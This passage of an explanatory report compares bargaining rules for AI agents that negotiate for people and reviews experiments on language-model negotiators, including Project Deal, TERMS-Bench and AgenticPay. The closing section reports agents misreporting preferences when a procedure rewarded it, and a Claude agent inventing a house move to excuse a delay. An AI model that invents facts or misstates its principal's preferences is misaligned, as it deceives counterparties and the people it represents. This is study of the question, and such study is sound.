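| Plain utilitarian | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative utilitarian | 8 | 6 | 3.1 |

The relative utilitarian rule is the most sensitive to both mistakes. The Nash solution is unaffected by the mistake about Ben's limit, but under it Ben loses 1.7 weekends if his agent misjudges his attitude to risk. Kalai–Smorodinsky is moderately sensitive to both. The egalitarian rule looks robust in the table only because the agents are assumed to already have a common scale for comparing Ana with Ben. Interviewing Ben alone could not give them that scale.

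An agent can apply the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by asking its principal about one proposal at a time, without learning their entire utility function. For the Nash solution, a mediator could ask Ana and Ben how much risk of losing the whole deal they would each accept for an extra tenth of a weekend. If the proposal gives them five weekends each, both should answer about 2%. If it gives Ben four and Ana six, Ben should accept a risk of about 2.4% and Ana only 1.6%, so the mediator should move weekends to Ben until their answers match.

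For Kalai–Smorodinsky, the mediator asks each person for their best possible result. It then asks what chance of getting that result, and otherwise getting nothing, they would consider as good as the current proposal. When Ben has 4.4 weekends, both should answer about 56%. Most people would probably find this easier than the Nash question, since few could reliably tell a 2% risk from a 3% one. A mistake of one percentage point would also matter much less when the true answer is 56%.

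### Letting the other side see

Agents also need to decide how much of what they know to share. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in three kinds of market, changing only what the agents knew about each other. In the main experiments, every agent in a market was a separate copy of the same model, told to maximise its own gain.

In the simplest market, a seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v* took turns proposing a price *p*. Each agent always knew its own number and that both numbers came from the range 20 to 100. In the *coarse* condition the agents also learned that a profitable price existed, and in the *full* condition they learned each other's exact number. Each model bargained over each of 15 cost–value pairs twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer starting.

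Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by its Nash product, scaled so that an equal division scores 1:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)².

A 75–25 split scores 0.75, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no deal scores 0. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide a fixed sum of money equally, so the score measures how close the agents came to all three.

Full information often produced more deals but less equal ones. With a limit of six messages, Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of negotiations with coarse information and in all of those with full information. But the average score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, about the score of a 96–4 split. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, while the score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

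Other models used the information differently. With failed negotiations counted as zero, GPT-6 Sol's average score at six messages rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when agents had full information. At that length, seven of the ten models did better with the extra information, and GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did worse. Longer conversations also helped. Under full information, agreements between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

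### Who has the last word

Much of the inequality came from the order of moves. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers who went first got 69% of the gains under coarse information and 97% under full information. When the buyer went first, full information reduced the seller's share from 27% to 0.4%. With full information, the first agent knows exactly what the worst offer is that the other could still profitably accept.

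The first agent has the same advantage in theory with six messages. The last message can only accept or reject, so the first agent also makes the last offer, in message five. If delay doesn't make a deal worth less and both agents care only about their own gains, the first agent can wait until then and offer the other almost nothing. Rubinstein's turn-taking game leads to nearly equal shares because it has no last offer and delay makes a deal worth less.

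Grok 4.7 came closest to this prediction. With six messages and full information, its sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when they responded. GPT-5.1's shares were less extreme, at 74.5% and 32.6%, but it too tended to get tougher near the end. Under full information, it made an offer in the fifth message in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it demanded more than it had before.

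In some negotiations where only one agent was informed, that agent responded to the first offer and got less than its uninformed counterpart, so knowing more did not always make up for moving second. Ana's agent should therefore check who can make the final offer before it reveals her minimum to Ben's agent. A platform could also avoid guaranteeing either agent the last offer, for example by ending talks at an unpredictable time.

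Full information was most useful when there was little to divide. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the total gain was at most 15, all six pairings scored higher with full information than with coarse information. When it was over 35, every pairing that included GPT-5.1 scored lower with full information. If only a few prices are acceptable to both sides, the main difficulty is finding one. A wider range of acceptable prices makes this easier but leaves the two sides more to disagree about.

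An agent can accept a losing deal even when it knows its principal's value exactly. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer with a value of 41.4 accepted a price of 55, although in its private explanation it had calculated that the deal would lose money and recommended rejecting it. Sonnet tried to accept a losing deal eight times in 90 negotiations where agents knew only their own numbers, five times in 90 coarse negotiations, and never under full information. The experiment's software blocked all 13 attempts. A principal's agent could use a similar check to compare every acceptance with the principal's minimum before it became binding.

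### Pricing a good deal out of existence

The second market was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each of whom could trade one item. All six submitted their prices at the same time and could not revise them. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Pairs traded at the midpoint of their two prices, until the auction reached a pair whose bid was below the asking price and stopped.

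In the coarse condition, agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs. In the full condition, they knew the exact numbers. The table shows what percentage of the greatest possible total gain the agents achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
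| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with full information. The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could profit from trading, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for prices further above their costs, and in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, buyers bid further below their values. A seller who knows the buyer would pay 90 may ask for 80, while a buyer who knows the seller's cost is 30 may bid 40. They then fail to trade, even though any price between 30 and 90 would benefit both.

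This resembles Nash's demand game, in which both sides get nothing if their demands are incompatible. Agents that can exchange several messages have time to notice that their demands conflict and adjust them, but these agents had only one chance. The gain from each trade was also fixed, so the agents had little to discover and were mostly competing over how to split it.

### The same fair rule, different estimates

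Agents can also fail to trade when neither is greedy. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 60. Both agents want to split the gain equally, which would mean a price of 50, but each has to estimate the other side's number. The seller's agent thinks the buyer's value is 70 and considers 55 fair, while the buyer's agent thinks the seller's cost is 30 and considers 45 fair. Each refuses to accept less than half of the gain it estimates, so they lose a deal worth 20.

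In general, if v̂ is the seller's agent's estimate of *v*, and ĉ is the buyer's agent's estimate of *c*, the seller asks for (*c* + v̂)/2 and the buyer offers (ĉ + *v*)/2. They trade only if

(v̂ − *v*) + (*c* − ĉ) ≤ 0.

The first bracket is how much the seller's agent overestimates the buyer's value, and the second is how much the buyer's agent underestimates the seller's cost. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the real gain. If the errors are unrelated and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount, about half of all worthwhile deals fail, however valuable they are.

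The same thing could happen at the cabin. Both agents might use the egalitarian rule but disagree about how much a weekend matters to each person. If Ben's agent thinks it matters twice as much to Ana as to Ben, it claims 6.7 of the ten weekends for Ben. If Ana's agent thinks it matters equally to both, it claims 5 for Ana, bringing the total to 11.7. Agreeing on a rule in advance doesn't guarantee a deal. The agents also need to agree on the facts, or each needs to accept somewhat less than its estimate of a fair share. In the example with prices, each would have to give up 5 from its target. Sharing the true numbers would solve the problem, but each side has a reason to misreport them.

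### Barter, and what "total gain" leaves out

The third market is the most like the cabin, because the agents had no money. Two agents each started with several units of one resource and one unit of another, and each preferred the resource that the other agent had more of. They could exchange up to eight messages. In the coarse condition, each agent knew which resource the other preferred, and in the full condition, each knew how much every unit was worth to the other.

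With full information, the total gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol and from 97.2% to 88.4% for GPT-5.1, but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. The stronger performers already found nearly the best trade from the rankings, and exact values helped them see how much more they could demand. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the agent that moved second had more room to make such counteroffers, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the other agent's fell by 22.5 points.

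Erdogan and colleagues call such counteroffers *extractive*. But a deal with a lower total can still be fair. In one market of the kind they used, Ana has three units of X and one of Y, and Ben has one of X and three of Y. X is worth 45 per unit to Ana and 95 to Ben, while Y is worth 55 to Ana and 5 to Ben.

| Deal | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 8,100 |
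| Ana gives 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 13,125 |
| Ana gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 9,600 |

If Ben's agent had proposed three for three, asking to keep one or two units of X would count as extractive. Yet without lotteries, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the second deal, and the egalitarian rule selects the third, which maximises the smaller gain. Only the plain utilitarian rule selects the first. The experiment applies that utilitarian standard because it measures success as the share of the maximum total. The agents that made extractive counteroffers weren't necessarily being fair, since they were trying to maximise their own gains. Erdogan and colleagues also note that gains can be less equal under full disclosure.

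Exact values were more useful when trades were more complicated. With ten resources, they improved the best proposal for all ten models and the final total for nine. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Conversation could partly replace disclosure. When agents started with no information about each other's values, raising the message limit from two to twelve increased GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when they started with full information.

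### Telling a mediator instead

A principal might be willing to give exact preferences to a neutral mediator but not to the other side's agent. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator with four models in 30 of the barter markets. A third copy of the model proposed a trade meant to maximise the total gain, and each trading agent privately accepted or rejected it.

The mediator came close to the maximum total when it had exact values. Agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information than with full information. This supports giving detailed preferences to a mediator but not to the other side.

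The mediator did worse than direct negotiation when it had only coarse information or less, because it could not ask questions, while the agents could learn from each other's messages. After an interview like the ones in Project Swap, a mediator might do better to ask follow-up questions than to make one proposal from limited information. The test changed several things at once, including the instructions and the way the agents communicated, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who received the information.

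The mediator also needs a rule for choosing what to propose. In the example, a mediator that maximises the sum of the gains would propose three X for three Y, and both agents could accept because both would gain something. A mediator that maximises the product of the gains would propose two X for three Y, and Ana would gain 75 instead of 30. The experiment did not test a mediator that maximises the product.

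A mediator that knows the utilities can find the Nash solution through small adjustments, as Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. The mediator keeps moving the proposal towards one party as long as that party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. In the cabin example, this gives each party five weekends.

### When people can only point

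People often know which way they would like a proposal to change but can't quantify that preference. Gupta and colleagues designed a mediator that needs only each party's favourite outcome and the direction in which that party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate this direction by suggesting small changes and asking whether each is better, worse or about the same.

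Giving both directions equal weight fails in the cabin example because the mediator never moves from its first proposal. If that proposal gives Ben two weekends, Ana wants him to have fewer and Ben wants more, so the two directions cancel out and the mediator stops at two. If it had started at seven, it would have stopped there.

Gupta and colleagues instead weight each direction by the distance from the current proposal to that party's favourite. Their *direction-based bargaining solution* works as follows:

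1. The mediator asks for the favourites. Ana wants Ben to have no weekends, and Ben wants eight.
2. It starts somewhere, say at two weekends for Ben. That is two away from Ana's favourite and six away from Ben's, so the net pull is four weekends towards Ben.
3. It moves a fraction of that distance. If the fraction is a quarter, the next proposal is three weekends.
4. It repeats the calculation, which gives 3.5, then 3.75, and so on towards four, where the two pulls are equal.

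Ben gets four weekends from any starting point, compared with 4.4 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and five under Nash. For problems with many parties and several things to decide, Gupta and colleagues prove that the process approaches an efficient outcome if everyone's preferences are smooth and sufficiently curved. Their experiments on assigning positions in a formation and dividing a stock portfolio supported the theory.

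They also prove that no mediator that sees only directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In their example, two parties choose a number *x* between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has a cost of *x*², while the second wants 1 and has a cost of (*x* − 1)². Each would have a cost of 1 without a deal, and both solutions select ½. If the first party's cost is *x*⁴ instead, the directions don't change, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and Kalai–Smorodinsky to about 0.62. The mediator can't tell the two problems apart, so it must get at least one wrong.

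The direction-based solution stays at ½ in both cases. This protects people from an agent that knows which outcomes they prefer but misjudges how they feel about risk. It also means that a real difference in how strongly they feel doesn't change the result.

When a mediator picks the midpoint between two people's favourite options, the result depends on how the mediator describes those options. Suppose two friends are choosing a speed for a 120-kilometre drive, and one prefers 60 km/h while the other prefers 120 km/h. The midpoint is 90 km/h. If the mediator records journey time instead, their favourites are 120 minutes and 60 minutes, and the midpoint of 90 minutes means driving at 80 km/h. Choosing units is even harder when a deal combines hours, dates and places.

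The calculation also leaves out what happens without a deal. If Ben could have five weekends at a cottage without a deal, he would reject the four the mediator proposes. The mediator would therefore need to exclude proposals that either side would refuse.

### When people can only rank

For a short list of options, a mediator can work with rankings alone. It starts with each party's first choice, then adds their second choices, their third and so on, until some option appears on both lists. Game theorists call this *fallback bargaining*. If Ana and Ben divide the cabin by whole weekends, the efficient options give Ben from zero to eight. Ana ranks these from zero up and Ben from eight down, so the first option to appear on both lists is four weekends, the fifth choice of both.

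The method needs no gambles, common scale or measure of distance, so it is practical for two assistants choosing a meeting time. But it treats the step from a first choice to a second as equal to the step from a fourth to a fifth, even if one is trivial and the other would seriously disrupt someone's week. The outcome also depends on which options are listed. If the mediator adds 6.5 and 7.5 weekends to the nine options, the first option to appear on both lists becomes five weekends for Ben, even though neither person's preferences have changed and neither new option is chosen.

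The accuracy of rankings also depends on how well the agents know the people they represent. An agent can safely assume that Ben prefers five weekends to four, but it can assume little about which of two novels he would enjoy more. A mediator using the rankings from Project Swap would have started with about four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

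## How language-model agents negotiate in practice

In most experiments on negotiating agents, researchers tell each agent to get a good deal but don't give the agents a rule for sharing gains, so the division depends on how the models haggle. Most of these experiments concern prices. Like Erdogan and colleagues' simplest market, the price experiments can show how close agents come to an equal split, but they can't distinguish between the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

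### Easy agreement, poor contracts

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Forty have one buyer and one seller, and the other 120 add competing buyers, competing sellers or both. Each of five models played both sides. Agents proposed a complete contract in every message, and the two sides reached a deal if they proposed the same one within 20 rounds.

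The contracts include a price and other terms, such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. Changing the price only moves money from one side to the other, but changing another term can raise the total gain. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a chair that costs the seller $60, and same-day delivery is worth $25 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. Including same-day delivery raises the total gain from $40 to $60, the largest possible, and a price of $95 gives each side $30.

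Agents can fail to reach that contract in two ways. They can agree on slow delivery at $80, which gives each side $20 but loses a third of the possible total gain. Or they can agree on same-day delivery at $80, which achieves the full gain but splits it unevenly, with $45 for the buyer and $15 for the seller.

Liu and colleagues express each side's gain as a fraction of the largest possible total. The next table gives averages over all 160 tasks. Failed negotiations count as zero, as do deals that left one side worse off than no deal.

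| Model | Timed out | Total gain | Smaller gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.7% | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Best possible | 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agents nearly always reached a deal, but rarely a good one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the efficient frontier most often, in 21.2% of its deals, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Only about 8% of either model's deals were both efficient and fair, and no model did better than 8.9%. The fairness test was also lenient, requiring only that the product of the two sides' utilities be at least 0.20, which an efficient deal can reach with a split as uneven as 72–28.

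We can estimate from the averages how unequal the deals were. Gemini's average total was 0.54 and the smaller gain averaged 0.148, which leaves 0.392, or 73% of the total, for whichever side did better. The same calculation gives between 71% and 76% for the other models. Competition could justify some of this inequality, because a seller with a second buyer has a better alternative and the Nash solution may give that seller more than half. But Gemini's figure was still 70% in the tasks with one buyer and one seller.

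The prompt did not tell the agents to share equally. It asked buyers to look for a good deal and sellers to maximise profit "while being reasonable". Wasting a third or more of the possible gain is harder to excuse than an unequal split, because it helps neither principal. Before each message, the agents wrote a private estimate of the other side's limit and tactics. Without that step, Qwen's score fell by 3.5 points out of 100 in tasks with one buyer and one seller and by 5.7 in the larger markets. A more elaborate method, simulating the opponent, added only 1.4 points on a sample of 32 tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is in finding ways to trade one term against another.

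That weakness would matter even more in negotiations that don't involve money. Two agents that overlook same-day delivery can still divide the remaining gain by adjusting the price, but agents that divide school holidays or microscope hours have no price to adjust and can trade only the terms themselves.

### What a high deal rate hides

An agent can reach a deal almost every time and still do badly for the person it represents. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the TERMS-Bench test. Thirteen language models each negotiated a price 1,800 times, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price could benefit both sides, and the agent was supposed to recognise that and leave.

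The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, a hidden degree of urgency and a hidden attitude (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). In each round the program moved its price part of the way to its limit:

new price = old price − λ(old price − limit) + random noise.

A higher λ means a larger concession. Urgency and a conciliatory attitude raise λ, and an aggressive attitude lowers it. GPT-5.2 put the program's moves into words but did not influence its prices. Since every model faced the same program in the same situations, differences in the results come from the models.

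Zhang and colleagues also tested a very simple strategy, which concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer.

| Agent | Deals reached when one was possible | Agent's share of the gain in those deals |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% |
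| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Simple 30% strategy | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% |

TERMS-Bench ranks agents by how much they gain for their own side, so the top agents are among the farthest from an equal split. Doubao came closest to an equal split on average and finished second from last among the language models. Someone choosing an agent to bargain for them would prefer GLM-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, while someone who wanted equal gains might prefer Doubao. If developers train their models to score well on tests like this one, they will move them away from all three rules that recommend an equal split.

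An average share of 52% also doesn't mean that Doubao's individual deals were equal, since very good and very bad deals could average out. Two strong agents can't both get 70% when they negotiate with each other, so their shares against this program don't predict how they would split a deal.

The opponent's tone affected the agents more than it should have, since none of the bargaining solutions gives any weight to the warmth of a message. In some versions, the opposing program's messages reflected its real attitude, and in others they revealed little about it. Every model gained less when the messages were informative, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the available gain. Zhang and colleagues think that agents conceded too much to a warm opponent and responded badly to pressure.

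Better information did not reliably help either. In one variation, the agents received the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits in every round. This closed 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. The agents' own estimates of those traits did not improve over ten rounds.

Each model bargained in much the same style against every type of opponent, while styles differed far more between models. The models' ranking also stayed similar when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. A principal who picks a model therefore also picks a fairly stable way of dividing gains, even if nobody designed it as a bargaining rule.

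### Open high, concede slowly

In December 2026 Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), did not name the models or the winner. The numbers match those in an April paper, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. These models all date from 2025 and were no longer leading models by the time of the announcement.

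Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. A price that would benefit both sides existed for 400 of the products but not for the other 200. Each agent knew its own price limit and the product's past prices, and a negotiation lasted at most ten rounds. The agents made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers never had to guess whether a price in a message was a real offer.

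In this tournament, the model with the largest share of the gains also had the highest deal rate, although we might expect a tough bargainer to lose more deals. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close. The most accommodating model had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate of any buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues explain the result as price discrimination, or charging each buyer close to the most it will pay. A seller learns how strongly each buyer resists by starting high and lowering its price slowly. If a buyer concedes quickly, the seller learns that the buyer can pay more. The price then depends on the buyer's resistance, and nothing in this process moves it towards an equal split.

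This result also matters for the choice between firm and moderate agents in the cabin negotiation, where two firm agents sometimes failed to agree. The most successful agent in the tournament was firm at first and flexible later, so an agent can be firm without losing many deals. However, the researchers' prompt had recommended aggressive opening offers and gradually smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice. Sellers also always named the first price, which may have helped them.

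The same paper shows how training can change the way an agent divides gains. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them reach fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rate but reversed some of the increase in share. The reward was the same for sensibly walking away as for accepting a losing deal, so the models learned to close deals. A developer who sets a reward for negotiation therefore influences how the gains are shared, even without a bargaining solution in mind.

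Other experiments also find that more capable models bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which covers supply-chain contracts, the model's capability determined how much of the possible gain the agents achieved and how reliably they avoided money-losing contracts. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 did exercises from a negotiation course for business students and matched or outperformed students who had taken a semester of instruction. Neither result shows that better bargainers share more equally.

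### People, models and a purpose-built program

Agents can also achieve the same total as people while bargaining very differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a program written for the purpose. Each game had three players, who each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another. Each game had nine proposals, and players could not talk to each other. The players in a game were all people, all the same language model or all the program.

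The program was *Bayesian*, meaning it started with probabilities for the other players' values and updated them after every acceptance or refusal. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80% of the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off. People and GPT-4o both achieved between 54% and 69%, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved between 42% and 45%. Someone who compared only the total gains would have concluded that GPT-4o was a good substitute for a person.

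People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have gained them little or even left them worse off. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. GPT-4o's generous early offers could also leave it without chips it needed for better trades later.

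The one-for-one swaps don't follow any of the bargaining solutions, though they look fair. Suppose Ana values a blue chip at $0.20 and Ben values it at $0.55. If Ana swaps it for one of Ben's green chips, which they both value at $0.50, she gains $0.30 and he gains $0.05. Players could see how many chips changed hands but not what the chips were worth to others, so they equalised the number of chips. The students in Duffy and colleagues' experiment could see both sides' gains on their screens, and they equalised gains.

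GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now very old, and their generosity in 2024 is a poor guide to how current agents negotiate. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 took around 70% of the gain from the program. A more lasting lesson is that equal totals don't show that models and people divide them by the same standards. People may also make harsher offers to an agent than to another person if they learn that it concedes easily.

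### Project Deal

The experiments described so far gave agents invented preferences. In Project Deal, which Anthropic published in April 2026, the agents represented real people with real possessions. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each, and each had a budget of $100. The agents then bargained and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

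Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants later exchanged the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

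The next table gives Anthropic's estimates of what changed when a person had Opus instead of Haiku, and when a person asked for aggressive bargaining. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated difference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
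| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| | Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| | Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| | Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Aggressive instructions | Chance that a listed item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| | Price received, after allowing for higher asking prices | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| | Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

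The price differences were large relative to the goods' prices, which had a median of $12 and an average of about $20. Suppose a seller would accept $10, a buyer would pay $20, and two Haiku agents would settle on $15. By these estimates, giving only the seller Opus would raise the price to about $17.70 and the seller's share of the $10 gain to 77%. Giving only the buyer Opus would lower the price to about $12.55 and the seller's share to about a quarter. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

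Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these estimates. It assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from being better at finding keen buyers rather than from haggling.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily happen by chance.

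The fairness ratings are weak evidence that the deals were fair. An average near 4 could come from balanced deals or from a mix of unfair deals, some favoring one side and some the other. Participants also could not see how much the other side would have paid or accepted, so they could not compare their own gain with the other side's. The result does show that a principal's satisfaction is a poor check on how well an agent bargained. If Ana got one weekend fewer at the cabin because Haiku negotiated for her, she might be just as pleased with the deal.

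Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had asked for much higher prices in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the difference. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent kept up the act throughout. Still, a non-significant result in a market of 69 people can't rule out a small effect. Anthropic also cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results. In the later book-swapping market, Anthropic again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

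Project Deal shows that unequal skill leads to unequal prices when agents bargain with money. It doesn't show how Claude would divide something if neither side could pay the other. In that case, an agent's skill could take a different form, such as noticing that the other side cares little about part of what is being divided.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study with a smaller price gap. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than when the two sides' agents were equally capable. Those negotiations were simulated, and the two figures come from different goods and models, so neither is a general estimate of what a weaker agent costs.

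### Whether agents follow a rule they are given

The results above come from agents that could bargain in any way. A developer could instead tell them which standard to follow, though how well that works seems to depend on how exact the instruction is.

Agents usually respect a simple price limit. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, models broke their own limits in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a good deal was possible. When no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 did worst, selling below its minimum in 2.3% of cases, while o3 never did. The models had instructions to calculate their gain before every decision. In TERMS-Bench, twelve of the thirteen models never agreed to a deal when none could benefit both sides.

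Rare failures can still be expensive. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. The agent had negotiated a discount on the usual price of about $1,000 but ignored the buyer's budget.

Fairness is harder to specify than a budget. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* tested this with an invented hospital that had eight patients and too few intensive-care beds, ventilators, nursing hours and surgery slots. Two agents, based on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, debated the allocation for three rounds. One could look up passages about an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. The other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain social groups over patients with greater medical need.

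The researchers designed the problem so that no allocation was best under every framework. In an easy problem, the frameworks can all recommend the same allocation, so a test would not show which one an agent was following. For example, if one person is hungriest, the next slightly less hungry and so on, most frameworks will recommend the same order for handing out slices of cake.

The earlier comparison of utilitarian and prioritarian instructions showed that agents given a framework did not consistently do best by that framework's own measure. Debate still helped these agents partly restore access for patients whom a biased counterpart had neglected, and some final allocations met fairness standards that neither agent's separate proposal had met.

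The experiment is only indirect evidence about bargaining solutions. The agents were allocating resources to patients, so they had no principals to represent. They also had to interpret philosophical texts, whereas the Nash solution is a formula. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are known, ordinary software can calculate that Ben should get five weekends, and the language model only has to propose and defend that number. Shea and Yu's car seller, which came much closer to equal gains than GPT-4, worked partly this way.

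An agent that calculates the target may not stick to it. The other side can argue that the utilities are wrong, or press for one more concession. In TERMS-Bench, even a change of tone affected the result. A convincing test would give an agent a formula and the correct utilities, then measure how far a persuasive opponent could move it from the target.

A test of fairness instructions would also need to try more than one wording, because a casual instruction to be fair could have little effect even if a carefully written one worked. MIT Sloan reports that people from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' prompts in the competition behind Michelle Vaccaro's study of 180,000 negotiations, and that the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation and also used tactics specific to software. Contest entrants have a reason to refine their prompts, whereas the participants in Project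 Deal mostly made brief requests in an interview.

### Bluffs and inventions

An agent can apply a bargaining rule correctly and still mislead the other side about its principal's preferences. There is little direct evidence on how often current models do this. AgenticPay prompted agents never to reveal their price limits, but keeping a limit secret is different from lying about it. Its scores depend on the final contract and don't measure whether the agents' messages were true.

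Some results suggest that agents could make false claims and benefit from them. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt recommended pressure tactics, and agents in the matching experiments misreported their preferences when the procedure rewarded it. In TERMS-Bench, agents conceded too much to friendly messages, so a program or person could gain by pretending to be friendly.

Agents can also invent facts without any obvious motive. In Project Deal, one participant offered colleagues a free day with her dog. The agent that accepted the offer apologised for a delay and blamed it on a house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. This invention was harmless, but an agent that made up a competing offer in the same way could change the division, as Ben's invented cottage did.

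Agents seem able to detect one crude kind of trick. Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an outrageous condition to its message, such as a right to a refund for the next century. Sellers based on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently noticed the condition and refused. A false claim about preferences is harder to catch because it can be plausible. For example, Ana's agent couldn't tell from the sentence "Ben can use all ten weekends" alone whether it was true.

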